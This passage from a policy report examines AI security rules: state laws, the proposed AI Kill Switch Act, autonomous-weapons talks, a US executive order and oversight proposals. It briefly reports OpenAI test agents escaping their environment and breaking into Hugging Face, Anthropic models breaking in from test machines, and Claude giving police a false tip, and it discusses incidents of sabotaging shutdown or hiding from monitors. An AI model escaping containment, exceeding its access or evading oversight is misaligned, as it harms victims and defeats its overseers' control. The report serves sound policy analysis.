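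Chinese developers' silence about military use doesn't prove that they are willing partners. Some may quietly avoid military work, and those that sell abroad have a reason to hide any work they do for the military, because the United States blacklists companies that it links to China's army. In 2022, the Chinese robot maker Unitree and five other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Two years later, Chinese soldiers displayed robot dogs carrying rifles, and Unitree said that it did not sell to the military.

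Many leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so an army can use those models without asking the developer. The same is true of American open-weight models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, even though its licence prohibited military use. Anthropic, by contrast, could negotiate over its two limits because the Pentagon needed a contract to use Claude.

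## Rules proposed and adopted for AI systems and their developers

A contract binds only those who sign it, and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon found other suppliers. A law can bind every developer in a country, and a treaty can bind rival armies. By December 2026, many laws and treaties had been proposed, but few binding rules existed. Most of these measures also address only one of the ways AI affects security. For example, a rule that keeps an AI agent from breaking into a company's systems does not prevent an AI from giving an officer bad advice.

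### Actions that nobody asked for

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally, but they don't need permission to release a model.

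A rule to prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would have to apply before a developer runs a model on its own network with tools and a possible route to the internet. Testing before release would not have prevented that break-in, because it happened during a test, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that carried out most of it.

For Anthropic's four break-ins, such a rule could have been very simple. The test machines were online by mistake, which someone could have discovered by trying to load a public web page from one of them. That check would not have been enough for OpenAI's agents, which found their own way out. But OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, and staff advised that the test could continue. A rule requiring developers to suspend a test until someone has explained the alarm might have prevented the intrusion, but it would also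 stop many tests unnecessarily.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, proposes that government-certified assessors periodically examine how the largest developers use and monitor powerful models internally. But its duty to report incidents covers only "deployed models". OpenAI published the blueprint on 2 June, seven weeks before disclosing the break-in. One of the two models involved was on sale and the other was not, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in under its own proposal.

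### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would bind companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system or cut off its users, and report any "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

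An incident counts if the system sabotages a lawful shutdown or hides what it is doing from a monitor. It also counts if the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, or if it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Once the department decides an incident has occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could appeal, but the order would remain in force during the appeal. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered.

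These provisions of the bill exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The red-teaming exclusion arguably would not have applied, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could easily have claimed that exception.

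A shutdown power would probably have made no difference, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but did not know what they were doing until the break-in was over. The 15-day deadline would not have helped either, since OpenAI announced its role a day after learning of it. The bill would also send reports to the department rather than the victim, and exempt them from freedom-of-information laws. The Philadelphia police, who learned of Claude's false tip only after 81 days, would have gained more from a duty to search for such incidents and warn those affected.

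The bill would be more useful in a slower emergency, when people can see that a system is doing harm but its developer is reluctant to lose the revenue. It would do little about open-weight models, which run on other people's machines.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026) reported in September that Senator Rand Paul had blocked a fellow Republican's attempt to rush a kill-switch bill through the Senate. The headline was premature, but Paul's objection shows that some of the opposition comes from outside the industry.

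The FRONTIER Act, a broader bipartisan bill on oversight of frontier AI, originally barred states from imposing their own requirements for audits and incident reports. In November, one of its sponsors published an outline that would allow stricter state laws, but no new bill text has followed.

### People who act on a system's advice

Armed forces mostly write their own rules for using AI advice. The European Union's AI Act, one of the broadest AI laws, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

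The nearest thing to an international text is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from government experts who met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Under the draft, states would train operators in what an autonomous weapon can and cannot do, give them interfaces they can understand, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". States should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time and investigate possible violations of the laws of war.

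However, the draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention in those tasks. It does not cover Maven and Lavender, which leave approval to a person. Its safeguards against automation bias would therefore not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab or to the 20-second checks in Gaza.

Rules for decision-support systems would therefore have to come from somewhere else. Training is the easiest to require, but given the experiments on cadets, a training rule should measure both how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Airport screening software sometimes projects an image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag to test whether the screener notices. An army could similarly hide known schools and clinics among the targets in an exercise, along with genuine targets that look doubtful, and count both kinds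 of mistake.

A large headquarters could accommodate a minimum review time, though missile defence would need an exception because seconds matter. As with the strikes in Gaza, the extra time would achieve little unless the officer also had other evidence to consult.

At Minab, people reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence. A more useful rule there would have blocked the strike until a named officer had resolved those warnings.

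Records of AI advice could show whether software moved the school in Minab up the target list, though they would not have saved anyone there. A useful record would include the model's version, what it recommended, what the officer saw and how long the officer looked at it. Armies could also use these records to identify strikes that relied on AI and compare them with the rest. The records would be secret, so their value depends on whether anyone outside the chain of command may read them. No treaty requires such records or a minimum review time.

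### Agreements between rival armies

If armies hand decisions to machines because they fear their rivals will, a rule that binds only one army is hard to sustain. Two steps in November 2026 were aimed at several states at once.

On 21 November, the parties to the weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

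The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, so diplomats will have a text to start from. In a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complains that important paragraphs were lost and that a few delegations demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own form of human control, an approach that would permit almost anything.

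Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the major military powers. Frustrated governments did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. The ban led many countries to destroy their stocks. But in 2025 five members that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving, because they thought they might need mines against a neighbour that had never joined. Fast autonomous weapons would probably give members of a similar treaty the same reason to leave.

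The other step was a reported agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, although China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

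The agreement is broader but vaguer than one from November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer who glances at a name for 20 seconds is "involved", so neither the war on Iran nor the strikes in Gaza would clearly have broken it. It is also hard to verify. Each side can count the other's missile silos by satellite but cannot see whether a person approved a launch, and an army can switch a weapon to automatic with a software update. The statement may still be useful as a basis for talks, but it gives neither side much reason to stop preparing for the other's automated weapons.

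### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The main federal rule for developers, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The section setting out this process does not authorise mandatory licensing or mandatory approval before release.

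If the order had existed in April, the NSA could have had Mythos Preview for up to a month before Apple or Microsoft did. That would have given officials more warning, but it might also have delayed the companies that were fixing their software. The government would not have received early access to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face case, because the 30 days depend on a planned release. The order also does not require companies to report discoveries, and Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the weaknesses in cryptography voluntarily.

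The order also addresses the slowest step in the software case. It told agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to check newly found flaws and decide which to patch first. Overstretched maintainers needed this kind of help much more than another list of flaws.

The review may be less voluntary than it looks. The ban on licensing limits only that section of the order, and in the same month the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models. If VandeHei is right that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, a developer may not feel free to decline. A legally voluntary review that developers cannot refuse in practice also subjects them to standards that companies and courts cannot see, which an open licensing system would not.

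### Proposals for stricter oversight

OpenAI's blueprint would make testing compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards. But it could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and hire an independent auditor every year. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

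This would improve on the June order because a developer could not refuse the test. It would also suit OpenAI, since one national rule without a government veto is easier to accept than several state laws that may become stricter. The blueprint defends this design on the grounds that CAISI first needs staff, money and expertise. That is reasonable for the first few years, but it doesn't explain why the government should never be able to stop a release.

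A more intrusive option is to station government examiners inside the companies. US regulators keep resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and examiners at the largest banks. At OpenAI, an examiner who could see internal alerts might have asked in June why a test that had triggered an alarm was still running. Examiners would also see models that a company never releases, which a pre-release review misses. Neither the June order nor OpenAI's blueprint provides for resident examiners.

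Examiners who work closely with a company may still fail to act. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them. AI examiners would probably depend even more on the company to explain what they were looking at. They would also learn of new security flaws as soon as the company did, which would worry anyone who distrusts the NSA.

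Employees of the companies have asked for the ability to slow the whole industry down, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signers. The signers want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but they don't call for a slowdown now.

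The signers argue that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, so a company can stop briefly by itself, but this does not show that it could sustain a long pause. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind the three state laws urged the companies to coordinate their pace without waiting for the federal government.

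The statement is not binding and would not have changed any of the incidents. If the tools existed, they would matter mostly in Cotra's scenario of a company with a runaway lead. They would have to show each company and government that the others had slowed down, and nobody can yet verify this reliably for research inside a private data centre.

### Whom experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

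On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' median rating for the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated as one group, got 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. The experts agreed about developers especially often on malicious use and the safety of AI systems.

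The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. They gave one estimate assuming no new safeguards and another assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
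| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These percentages are too uncertain to take literally. People who study AI risks are probably more worried about them than others are, and specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than good forecasters do. Comparing the rows is more useful. With safeguards, the estimate for competition falls by more than half, but the estimate for concentration of power falls by only about two fifths.

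The responsibility ratings are little help in dividing up the work, because developers and governments scored high on almost everything. Saeri and colleagues also asked about responsibility as a single quality, so a high score might mean that a party could fix the problem, should fix it, or is causing it. This ambiguity matters most where a government is both regulator and user. The Pentagon, for example, decides how Maven is used and would have a large say in any rules for it.

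### State control or wide access

Rules that give the state more power over developers limit what a company can do, but whoever runs the state then holds that power. The alternative is to let many people use and modify powerful models, which makes a monopoly harder to keep but also gives criminals and hostile governments more means to do harm.

Supporters of state control can point out that nobody elected the heads of AI companies, and that safety checks at both OpenAI and Anthropic failed to stop their models from attacking real organisations. Only a government can bind every company in its territory, and only a government has classified intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse a model. Developers also cannot take back an open-weight model if it turns out to be good at designing a virus. Anthropic makes part of this case. According to Willison (2026), it did not sign a summer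 open letter supporting open-weight models, and Amodei warned of their use in cyberattacks and biological attacks, though the company said it had never advocated a ban.

Supporters of wide access have good evidence too. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to investigate the break-in, and hospitals outside Project Glasswing had to wait for others to protect them. The treatment of Anthropic also shows what a government may do with its leverage. Under the Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order would take effect before any judge had seen it, and the department could take five days to answer a first appeal. The bill requires a covered incident and a report to Congress, and it gives the company a right to go to court, but a company could lose a great deal in those five days.

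The two positions are partly compatible. Cotra's proposal that companies sell any model they use internally would widen access, but an outside party would have to check compliance. A state could also require tests of every model and let developers publish the weights of those that pass.

In cybersecurity, the effect of holding back a new model depends largely on whether attackers already have one as good. In an invented example, a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws. If its developer holds it back for six months, a small group of partners patches 100 flaws a month during that time. Once everyone has the model, defenders patch 300 a month. The table counts exposure in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one unpatched flaw that attackers can find for one month.

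| | Attackers get the model only on general release | Attackers already have an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Held back for six months | about 270 | about 4,470 |
| Released at once | about 1,670 | about 1,670 |

Holding the model back is much better in the first case and much worse in the second. The result also depends on who does the patching. If volunteers are the bottleneck and wide access raises the pace of patching only from 100 to 120 a month, immediate release lowers exposure only from about 4,870 to 4,170, even in the second case. The argument for wide access is considerably weaker for biological weapons, because protecting people takes longer than patching software.

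Some of the facts that would settle the argument are measurable. Researchers could track how soon open-weight models match the best restricted ones at finding new flaws, and what share of flaws attackers exploit before a patch exists. Developers could publish how often their filters block people defending a network. The government could disclose how many models it has delayed since June and why. The case for giving it more power would be stronger if most delays led to a specific repair, and much weaker if they fell mainly on companies that had quarrelled with the administration.
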